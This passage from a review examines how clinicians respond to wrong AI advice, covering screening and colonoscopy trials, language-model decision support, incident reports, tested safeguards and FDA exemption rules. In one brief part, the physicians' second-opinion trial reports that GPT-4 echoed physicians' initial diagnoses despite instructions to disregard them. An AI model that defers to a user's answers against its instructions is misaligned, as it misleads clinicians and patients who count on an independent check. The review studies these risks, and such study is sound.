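| Women recalled for further tests | About one in ten before the software, at the early adopters | About one in fifty |

The older software gave the radiologist more to look at on every image. In the Swedish trial, the score was also used to assign readers, with two for high-scoring examinations and one for the others. Some of the gain may therefore come from better use of the second reader, with no change in how radiologists respond to advice. Radiologists may also search an examination more carefully when they know it has a high score. Sorting by risk also makes cancers more common among the examinations that get the closest attention, which should weaken the prevalence effect.

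Nobody has separated these effects, and the trial was not designed to. It tested whether women do better under the new arrangement as a whole, which is what people running a screening programme would want to know. It doesn't show that AI marks improve a radiologist's judgement of a given mammogram, and hospitals that buy similar software but keep a single reader for every woman cannot assume the same benefit.

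The sensitivity figures also need some unpacking. Researchers count the cancers that screening finds and add the interval cancers, which are those that come to light after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Sensitivity is the share that screening found:

With AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

The figures are cancers per 1,000 women, and rounding explains the small difference from the published 73.8%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, a drop that could be due to chance. So most of the rise in sensitivity comes from cancers that would not have surfaced within two years. Some of these will be slow-growing cancers that are easier to treat when found early, and others might never have caused the woman any trouble. Sánchez points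 out that the trial did not measure this kind of overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which are less dangerous.

About 82 women in the AI group had an interval cancer, compared with about 93 in the other group. Some of the 82 may have had a cancer that two radiologists would have seen, but that was missed because a low AI score sent them to a single reader or because the reader passed over an area the AI had not marked. The trial's averages cannot show whether there were no such women or several dozen.

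### A language model that checks the work

Evidence on language models in ordinary practice is much newer. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult and others did not. The tool used GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, which took part in the study.

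AI Consult runs automatically in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record. At several points, such as when she enters a diagnosis or a prescription, it checks what she has written. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one, which the clinician has to open and read. She can then change her entry or leave it.

Independent physicians rated the visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. Korom and colleagues estimate that giving the tool to every Penda clinician would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year, or about one in every 18 visits, and treatment errors in 29,000.

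Patients' own reports differed much less between the groups. When staff followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so this measure would detect only a large effect. The physicians rated each visit from its written record, and the tool also prompts clinicians to complete their records, so part of the improvement in ratings may reflect better notes rather than better care.

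The study traced no harm to the tool's advice. That is encouraging, but harm could be traced only if someone noticed that a patient was worse off and connected this with the advice. The 16% is again a net figure, so it does not show how many errors the tool caused.

AI Consult is unusual in that researchers could measure how often its errors pass into clinicians' decisions. The clinician enters a diagnosis before she sees any comment on it, so the software can store her entry from before and after each warning. Independent physicians could rate both versions, and the visits in which a right entry became a wrong one would give a direct count of errors of commission in real clinics. Errors of omission would be harder to count, because a clinician who has come to rely on the green light may enter her first version with less care.

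The tool should also be safer than one that offers its answer first, because the clinician has already formed her own view, as the intensive-care doctors in Festor's simulation had, and can compare it with the warning. But according to Korom and colleagues, the benefit depended on actively encouraging clinicians to respond to the warnings as well as on installing the tool. Such encouragement may lead clinicians to follow more wrong advice as well as more right advice.

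### Whether the skill to catch errors lasts

All of the studies so far treat the clinician's ability as fixed. If relying on the tool weakens that ability, she will catch fewer of the tool's errors after a year than she did at the start, and an experiment lasting an afternoon will not show the change.

The evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like one. The doctor can move the camera closer to inspect the spot, so a false box delays her by a few seconds. Sánchez reviews two randomised trials in which the software raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in a trial of 1,058. In the first trial, the gain was mostly in adenomas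 smaller than a centimetre. Neither trial followed patients to see whether fewer of them developed cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced it. The centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 and then used it for some examinations and not for others. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

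A fall of six percentage points is about two-thirds the size of the smaller of the two gains in the randomised trials. If it reflects a real loss of skill, a doctor who normally works with the software would be noticeably worse at finding adenomas when it fails. She would also be more likely to miss an adenoma that the software hasn't boxed, because she has to find it unaided.

However, the study's design allows other explanations. The patients in the two periods were different people and were not randomly assigned. The centres also became much busier, performing 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, counting those with and without AI. Doctors with more patients may examine each bowel faster.

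The examinations done with AI in the later period add to the doubt, because they found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived. In the randomised trials the software raised detection by 9 to 14 points, so one would expect a rate well above 30% if nothing else had changed. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were searching less well in every examination, because of haste or a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for.

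Even if the software did have an effect, the doctors may not have lost skill. A doctor who has done thousands of examinations is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. She may instead have got used to waiting for the software's box, and paid less attention when she knew that none would appear. Her attention might recover after a few weeks without the software, whereas lost skill would need retraining. A better study would also follow doctors at similar centres that had not yet bought the software over the same months, and would retest the doctors who had used it after a period without it. The evidence so far supports no stronger label than the one Sánchez gives it, a "signal", which means a finding that rests on a single study or on a design open to confounding.

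The concern is greater for doctors in training, who may never learn the skill. The Polish doctors had learned to search a bowel long before they had software that drew boxes for them, so the study does not show how well trainees who have always had the software would learn to search.

### What reaches an incident report

Hospitals and manufacturers also report individual failures to regulators. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang, Coiera and Magrabi (2023) analysed 266 reports made to the FDA between 2015 and October 2021 about medical devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described harm to a patient and 66% described a hazard that could have caused it.

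Few of the reports involve a clinician following a wrong answer, which is what the experiments studied. In 93% of the reports, the problem was with the device. The most common contributor, in 82% of all reports, was the data going into it, such as an image that the system had failed to capture properly. Problems with how people used the device made up the other 7%, or about 19 reports, and were about four times as likely as device problems to involve harm.

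That fourfold ratio may overstate how much more dangerous mistakes in use are, because reports of misuse may come mostly from cases that ended badly. A scanner that fails to produce an image is a nuisance, so staff will report it even if nobody gets hurt. But if a doctor misunderstands an output and nothing bad follows, she may never find out, and nobody else has a reason to report it.

Investigations have documented a few incidents in detail. The physician Robert Wachter describes one in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). In 2013 a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, ordered an antibiotic for a 16-year-old boy. She meant 160 milligrams, but the ordering screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the software multiplied the dose by his weight. It warned of an overdose, but the doctor and then a pharmacist dismissed the warning, as they dismissed many others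 every day, and a robot packed 38½ tablets instead of one.

The nurse thought the number of tablets was strange. She scanned the bar code on the packages, and the system confirmed that the dose was right because it matched the order. She gave the boy all the tablets. He had a seizure but survived. The scanner could only compare the tablets with the order, so it repeated the order's error, and the nurse no longer had a reason to call someone. The case involves no AI, but the same thing can happen with any program that checks an answer against the wrong data.

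In another case, the wrong advice was deliberate. In January 2020 Practice Fusion, a US supplier of electronic health records, agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. It admitted taking payments from an opioid manufacturer in exchange for an alert designed to increase prescriptions of the manufacturer's drugs. The US Department of Justice said that drug companies' marketing staff had helped to design alerts in the software, and that these did not always reflect accepted medical standards. To the doctor, such an alert would have looked like any other clinical advice. The settlement concerned the payments, so it did not establish whether any patients received an opioid that their doctor would not otherwise have prescribed.

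### Why a followed error seldom looks like a machine error

When a clinician follows wrong advice, the record usually shows her decision and not the advice. For example, if a computer misreads an ECG as atrial fibrillation and the doctor accepts the reading, the chart may list the diagnosis and an anticoagulant under the doctor's name. If the patient bleeds two years later, the hospital may record a known side effect of the drug. To trace the bleed to the computer's error, someone would have to find the old ECG, reread it and notice that both the computer's reading and the doctor's diagnosis were wrong. Bogun's team reread ECGs in this way for more than a thousand patients, but hospitals have no routine reason to do so when a patient bleeds.

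Decision-support software can be wrong even when it works as its maker intended, so errors often involve no malfunction. The form for reporting a faulty device hardly fits such errors, and a busy doctor who notices one will probably correct the chart without reporting it.

A single wrong output cannot show that a program is performing badly. Sánchez reviews an outside test of a sepsis warning program that hospitals were already using. The program scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 means it distinguishes patients with sepsis from others no better than chance, and 1 means it does so perfectly. Routine use had not revealed the problem because each clinician saw only her own patients' results.

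Clinicians also have a reason not to write down that they followed AI advice. According to legal scholars whom Schwartz and colleagues cite, a physician who harms a patient by following AI advice that departs from the standard of care can probably be held liable. If she wrote that she had acted because the AI recommended it, she would be admitting that she had not checked the advice.

Errors of omission are hardly ever traced to the software. If a radiologist misses a cancer that the software also left unmarked, her report and the software's output both record the mammogram as normal. When the cancer appears a year later, a reviewer may find it on the original image and correctly conclude that the radiologist overlooked it. But he can't tell from the image or the report whether she would have seen it without the software.

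## Trials of ways to help clinicians catch errors

Switching the software off would stop clinicians from following its wrong advice, but they would lose its right advice too. A good safeguard lowers the uptake of wrong advice (*w*) without lowering the uptake of right advice (*r*) too much. The acceptable fall in *r* depends on the machine's accuracy. In the worked example, where the clinician is 80% accurate and the machine 90%, only the machine is right in 180 of 1,000 cases and only the clinician is right in 80. A safeguard that lowers *r* by 0.1 therefore loses 18 corrections, and it must lower *w* by 0.225 to prevent as many induced errors. If the machine is 60% accurate, the same fall in *r* loses 12 corrections, and *w* needs to fall by only about 0.04 to offset them.

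A safeguard can therefore be worthwhile with a weak tool but do more harm than good with a strong one. Few of the trials report both *r* and *w*. Many report only a single score, which could rise because clinicians rejected more wrong advice or because they accepted more right advice.

### Explanations

An explanation should give the clinician something to check. If a heat map on a chest X-ray shows that the program based its diagnosis of pneumonia on the ribs, the clinician has a reason to reject the diagnosis.

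*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested heat maps with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep up with the body's needs, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. Some of the AI's predictions came from a standard model, and others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the image areas that each prediction was based on.

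| Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%) | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points (95% confidence interval, 2.7 points more harm to 7.2 points less). This reduction could be due to chance, though a modest benefit remains possible. The clinicians kept the full benefit of the standard model. A heat map shows where the program found its evidence but not what the evidence is supposed to mean, so a clinician who sees a highlighted patch of lung can easily supply a meaning herself.

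In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's answers in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the answers.

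| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong first diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column arise because the researchers counted wrong diagnoses with sound explanations separately from those with faulty ones.

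Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column does not support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. The extra accuracy more likely came from cases in which the model was correct. The model diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly when it wrote out its reasoning, and the radiologists may also have accepted its correct diagnoses more readily.

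In two further analyses, the researchers tried to remove the effect of differences in the model's accuracy between formats, but the results conflicted. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when they adjusted statistically for whether each answer was correct. It had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, though this excluded the cases in which the AI's help had made the most difference.

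When the advice was wrong, results were worst with the ranked list, although doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one. In three of the seven cases in which the first item was wrong, the right diagnosis was lower on the list. The doctors in Novotny's study read ECGs well with a list of four proposals, but that list always included the right answer. Doctors may anchor on the first item of a ranked list. However, the model made different mistakes in each format, and those at the top of the ranked lists may have been harder to recognise than those in the other formats.

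### Withholding doubtful advice

Software could also show only the predictions that are likely to be right and leave the rest to the clinician, an approach engineers call selective prediction. Simulations of this approach usually assume that a clinician who receives no prediction decides as she would without the software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians and the same three causes of respiratory failure. Each cause has its own treatment (antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD), and a patient may need any combination of the three.

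Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Three of those six came from a set in which at least one of the AI's predictions was likely to mislead. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" instead of the misleading ones. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction, and also a few right ones because no real program could sort its own predictions perfectly.

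| Conditions with a misleading prediction | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed the treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got the treatment but did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians still missed about as many treatments as when they saw the misleading predictions, and significantly more than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating respiratory failure may be more dangerous than overtreating it.

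Clinicians still benefited from the predictions that the software showed them. Where the AI was mostly right, they made correct treatment decisions 76% of the time without AI, 81% when they saw all its predictions and 83% when the software withheld the misleading ones.

The results look better for diagnosis, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main measure. For conditions where the software's predictions were misleading, clinicians diagnosed correctly 63% of the time without AI, 53% when shown the predictions and 62% when the software withheld them. Compared with no AI, withholding raised missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% and lowered false diagnoses from 28% to 21%. Either change could be due to chance, but both suggest that clinicians took the message that a prediction had been withheld as a reason to think the disease was absent.

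### Why silence reassures

The clinicians had received a clear explanation of the message. Before they could continue, they had to select a statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should judge for themselves. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians nevertheless took a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, and that the visible predictions made the other conditions easier to overlook. For example, a doctor who sees a high score for heart failure has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness, so she may not ask whether the patient also has pneumonia.

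Habit could be another reason, since a missing alert usually does mean that nothing is wrong. If habit were the main cause, clinicians who had used decision support before should have been the most affected, but their missed treatments rose by only two points, compared with 13 points among the others. This difference does not rule out habit as the main cause, because the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test such subgroups properly.

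Misinterpreting a withheld prediction can greatly change a clinician's estimate of the chance of disease. Suppose 30% of patients like hers have pneumonia, and the program withholds its prediction equally often for patients with and without it. The chance of pneumonia when the program withholds a prediction is then still 30%. If she mistakes the missing prediction for a negative result from a program that detects 90% of pneumonias and correctly rules out pneumonia in 90% of other patients, she will put the chance at about 5%.

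A real program cannot consult the true diagnosis, so it would have to withhold the predictions it was least sure of. In the study, withholding a misleading prediction raised the accuracy of treatment from 50% to 55%. Withholding a correct one would lower it by about as much, from 81% to the unaided 76%, or by more if the missing prediction misled the clinician. As a rough estimate, then, at least half of the withheld predictions would have to be wrong for treatment decisions to improve overall, and about nine in ten of those withheld in the study were wrong.

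A program that withheld predictions that each had a 70% chance of being right would hide more than twice as many right predictions as wrong ones. It would still show the mistakes it made with high confidence.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Clinicians who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice, as the doctors in Festor's simulation did, can compare the two and should be less prone to anchoring. In the skin study from MIT and Columbia, physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first.

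Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, varied when 19 veterinary radiologists saw an AI's findings while looking for abnormalities on X-rays. Some saw the findings from the start, and others had to record a provisional reading first. Those who recorded a reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

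In the formula's terms, judging first lowered *r* as well as *w*. Suppose it lowers both by 0.1 in the worked example:

| Per 1,000 cases | Advice first (*r* = 0.6, *w* = 0.3) | Own judgement first (*r* = 0.5, *w* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 90% accurate: errors corrected | 108 | 90 |
| Machine 90% accurate: errors induced | 24 | 16 |
| Machine 90% accurate: clinician's accuracy | 88.4% | 87.4% |
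| Machine 60% accurate: errors corrected | 72 | 60 |
| Machine 60% accurate: errors induced | 96 | 64 |
| Machine 60% accurate: clinician's accuracy | 77.6% | 79.6% |

Having clinicians judge a case before they see the tool's advice prevents a third of the errors the tool induces, whether the tool is the better or the weaker one. It lowers overall accuracy by one percentage point with the better tool and raises it by two with the weaker one. A hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy for most patients to protect a group for whom the tool works badly, particularly if it does not know which patients belong to that group.

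In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians up to six vignettes and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The first-opinion group entered each case into the AI and saw its diagnoses before answering. The second-opinion group answered first using conventional resources, then entered the case and their answers into the AI and could revise those answers. The AI also compared its reasoning with the physician's and commented for and against each diagnosis.

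Physicians scored 75% before consulting the AI, 82% with it as a second opinion and 85% with it as a first opinion. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored close to 90%, so relying on it more would usually raise a physician's score. The trial can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong, because the researchers planted no errors and did not report separate results for cases where the AI made errors of its own.

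In the second-opinion group, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of cases) after they consulted the AI. Eleven of the 12 drops were of one point out of four. As in Friedman's experiment, some of the drops may have come from physicians reconsidering on their own rather than from the AI's advice.

The second opinion was also less independent than it appeared. In the second-opinion group, the AI received the physician's answers along with the case. Everett and colleagues found that these answers sometimes influenced the AI, even though they had instructed it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of first-opinion cases. Lopez and colleagues found the same effect when they gave an AI a simulated clinician's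 ideas.

Software could avoid both kinds of anchoring by generating the AI's answer from the case alone and hiding it until the physician has entered her own. Agreement between them would then be more informative, though she could still discount correct advice.

### A traffic light beside the advice

A signal that flags doubtful answers would help clinicians decide where to spend their time. Qazi's group, whose first trial measured the effect of planted errors, tested such a signal in 2026. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI diagnosed six vignettes. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

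Half of the physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence rating for the particular recommendation, with a coloured light. Three language models each rated the recommendation, and their average rating determined the colour. According to the trial's registry entry, the light was to be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

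Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three vignettes with errors, the gain on those three averaged about 15 points. In the group's earlier trial, errors in three of six vignettes lowered the score by 14.0 points, so the cues may have recovered about half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

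The 7.6-point figure is an average over sound and flawed advice, so it does not show how far the cues lowered *w* or whether they also lowered *r*. It also does not show which cue worked. The light probably contributed more, because it is the only cue that singles out particular recommendations.

### When the warning is wrong

A red light on sound advice may lead the physician to reject it. A green light on wrong advice is more dangerous, because it looks like confirmation from several independent sources and may persuade her not to check. The registry lists the raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also gave the advice, and the other two models, though from other companies, may share some of its mistakes because language models learn from much of the same text.

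Planted errors probably make the light look more effective than it would be in practice. If researchers replace a model's correct diagnosis with a wrong one, the model has a good chance of rating the wrong one as doubtful, because it would have answered differently. It is less likely to rate an answer as doubtful when the mistake is its own.

The number of errors also affects how much a physician can rely on a red light. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones.

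| Per 1,000 recommendations | Half wrong, as in the trial | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights on wrong advice | 400 | 40 |
| Red lights on right advice | 50 | 95 |
| Share of red lights that are justified | 89% | 30% |
| Wrong advice without a red light | 100 | 10 |

In the trial, a physician who learned to trust a red warning light would usually be right. In a clinic where 5% of recommendations were wrong, most red lights would be false alarms, and physicians might start to dismiss them, as they already dismiss many drug alerts. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but leave more wrong advice without a warning. If physicians take the lack of a red light to mean that advice is safe, they will check it less than they would have without any lights.

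The light could still reduce errors overall. Suppose physicians know the right answer in all 50 cases of wrong advice, and without the light they follow 30% of that advice (15 errors). With the light, they might follow 10% of the 40 wrong recommendations marked red (four errors) and 60% of the ten the light missed (six errors), for a total of ten. To find out whether the light has this effect, researchers would need to include wrong lights on purpose and report what physicians did with each combination of advice and colour.

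### Assigning responsibility

Physicians might check advice more carefully if they knew they would be held responsible for the result. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this with 96 licensed physicians on a Chinese online platform. For each of ten vignettes adapted from medical licensing questions, the physicians entered a diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their answer if the two differed.

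The researchers assigned 24 physicians to each of four groups. They gave the control group no statement about responsibility. They told a second group that the physician was fully responsible, and a third that the physician shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. The fourth group, assigned "dynamic" responsibility, saw reminders of accountability when the physician and the AI disagreed.

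| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% | +12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference. The interval is wide, so the statement might have helped or harmed by several points, but the trial does not support the idea that responsibility alone makes people better at detecting errors. Knowing who will be blamed for a wrong answer does not help a physician who has no cue that it is wrong.

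The 12.5-point gain from the reminders is large but hard to explain. Physicians in the equal-responsibility and reminder groups had no significant difference in initial accuracy, and they agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses at similar rates, yet their final accuracy differed by 22 points. The reminders must therefore have made physicians much better at choosing when to change their diagnoses. Readers cannot check this because the results do not separate cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong.

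The confidence figures add to the doubt. Liu and Wu scored each final answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then measured the gap between that score and the physician's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the reminder group, the average gap was 0.04. If they calculated it case by case, physicians were almost certain of their right answers and had almost no confidence in their wrong ones, which is hard to believe when they submitted a wrong diagnosis in 28% of cases. Liu and Wu may instead have compared each physician's average confidence with their average accuracy. That would make 0.04 plausible but would reveal much less about whether physicians knew which answers were wrong.

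The researchers recorded their plan before collecting data, though they entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. Each group had only 24 people, so another trial should repeat the result before a hospital relies on it. A larger trial would not fix another limitation of this kind of reminder. The reminders could not protect against mistakes that the physician and the AI both made, because the software moved straight to the next case when the two agreed.

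### Training

In Qazi's first trial, physicians who had taken a course on language models were still misled by some planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped. For example, if untrained physicians would have followed half of the wrong advice and trained ones followed a third, the course would have prevented many errors but left many others.

The trial of warning signals has the same limitation, because its registration required at least ten hours of training. Its results suggest that extra help can still improve trained physicians' work, but they don't show how much the training had already improved it.

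In Skitka's cockpit experiment, explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced errors of commission (following a wrong instruction) but not errors of omission (missing a problem because no alert appeared). This difference would make sense if training teaches people to question what they see, since a wrong instruction on the screen can remind them to do so, but when an alert is missing, nothing on the screen prompts them.

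*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites research suggesting that language models may help physicians more when training accompanies them. A larger average benefit could come entirely from better use of correct advice, with physicians catching no more errors than before. Training could also lead physicians to reject correct advice, as clinicians who knew machine learning well did in the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues.

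Medical schools have begun to try courses on using AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. To test whether a course helps clinicians catch errors, researchers would need to assign some clinicians to take it and others to wait, then give both groups correct advice, wrong advice and no advice on comparable cases. They would also need to repeat the test months later, in case complacency had undone the benefit.

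### The safeguards compared

The table rates the evidence on whether each safeguard helps clinicians reject wrong advice. This evidence is often weaker than the evidence that the safeguard raises their average score.

| Safeguard | Effect on wrong advice | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | Harm fell by about two points, possibly by chance | None seen in the use of right advice | Moderate: 457 clinicians, with an unaided comparison |
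| Step-by-step reasoning | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often as without it | None seen; overall accuracy rose | Weak: only four of the 20 answers were wrong |
| Withholding doubtful predictions | Prevented extra unneeded treatments but not extra missed ones | A real program would also hide right predictions | Moderate: 259 clinicians, but researchers used the true diagnoses to choose what to withhold |
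| Judging before seeing the advice | Less agreement with wrong advice | Less agreement with right advice | Weak: 19 veterinary radiologists; the trial with 70 physicians did not isolate wrong advice |
| Accuracy reminder and traffic light | Probably reduced the harm; the score rose by 7.6 points with errors in half of the vignettes | Unknown; false red lights could discourage use of right advice | Limited: one trial of 72 physicians, with planted errors |
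| Full responsibility for the physician | Unknown; overall accuracy did not change | Unknown | Weak: 24 physicians in each group |
| Reminders of responsibility at disagreement | Unknown; overall accuracy rose by 12.5 points | No protection when physician and AI share a mistake | Weak: 24 physicians in each group, with results that are hard to explain |
| Training | Fewer wrong instructions followed in a cockpit simulation; unknown for physicians | May also make clinicians reject right advice | Very weak: the physician trials had no untrained group |

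## Rules and courts that rely on the clinician to catch the error

Rules in the United States and the European Union depend on clinicians to catch the AI's errors, although no safeguard tried so far makes their checking reliable. When a clinician misses an error and a patient sues, a court may have to decide whether the clinician should have caught it.

### The American exemption for advice a clinician can review

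In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease generally counts as a medical device, so its maker has to meet the FDA's requirements, which can include a review before sale. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support from this regime. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, sets out four conditions. The software must meet all of them:

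1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
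4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not "rely primarily" on it when deciding about a patient.

The law relies on the clinician through the fourth condition, which requires that the software be meant to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. A company does not have to show that clinicians actually do this, or that they catch errors when they do. The FDA adds only that some developers may need to test whether users can carry out the review.

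Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the full document, includes the FDA's examples of what is exempt.

| Software | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that two drugs interact | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis | Compares the chart with published drug information |
| List of treatments for kidney failure, matched to guidelines | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis | Shows how the patient's details fit the guideline |
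| Detection of atrial fibrillation on an ECG | Device | Analyses a pattern |
| Marks on a medical image | Device | Analyses an image |
| Sepsis alarm | Device | Gives a specific output for an urgent decision |
| Ranked depression treatments, without the full studies behind the ranking | Device | The clinician cannot review the basis |

Most of the tools in the imaging and ECG experiments would therefore be devices. The FDA can ask for evidence that a device is accurate, which should reduce wrong outputs, but a clinician still has to notice the ones that remain. ECG programs have been devices for many years, and doctors have still failed to correct the programs' false readings of atrial fibrillation.

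### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

The FDA's current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, is not binding but describes how the agency intends to apply the law. It warns that automation bias can cause errors of commission and omission. The FDA expects the bias to be worse in urgent situations, when clinicians have too little time to consider other information. It therefore does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth condition.

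Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA relaxed its policy in 2026. Its 2022 guidance also discussed automation bias and urgency under the third condition. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* treats the removal of that discussion as widening the exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. On urgent decisions, Covington's reading seems better. As National Law Review notes, the FDA added language on urgency and automation to the fourth condition, and software that fails any one condition is still a device.

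The FDA's treatment of single recommendations may matter more. Software that gives one specific answer fails the third condition, but the FDA now says it will not enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will decide whether only one option is appropriate.

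In practice, the program may have to make that judgement for each patient. For example, the patient described earlier seems to have pneumonia but has a clot in the lung. If the program wrongly rates a clot as highly improbable, it will show only pneumonia and will not prompt the doctor to consider a clot.

### The expected review and the measured one

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that companies describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software and what information it uses. It also recommends that the output identify anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. That would help clinicians catch some errors, such as a falsely low risk score based on an incomplete record.

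The students in Lyell's prescribing experiment had time for an independent review and access to a drug reference that contained the right answer. They still withheld the safe drug in 64% of cases with a false alert, compared with 7% without alerts. Drug alerts are among the FDA's standard examples of software that can be exempt.

The evidence also does not suggest that clinicians are safe from automation bias when they have time. In Rosbach's study, pathologists followed the AI across the treatment cut-off as often without a countdown as with one. They also gave the AI's estimate slightly less weight than their own, so on average they did not rely primarily on it. A clinician can satisfy the wording of the fourth condition and still make an error caused by the AI, because even a modest shift in her judgement may change the decision.

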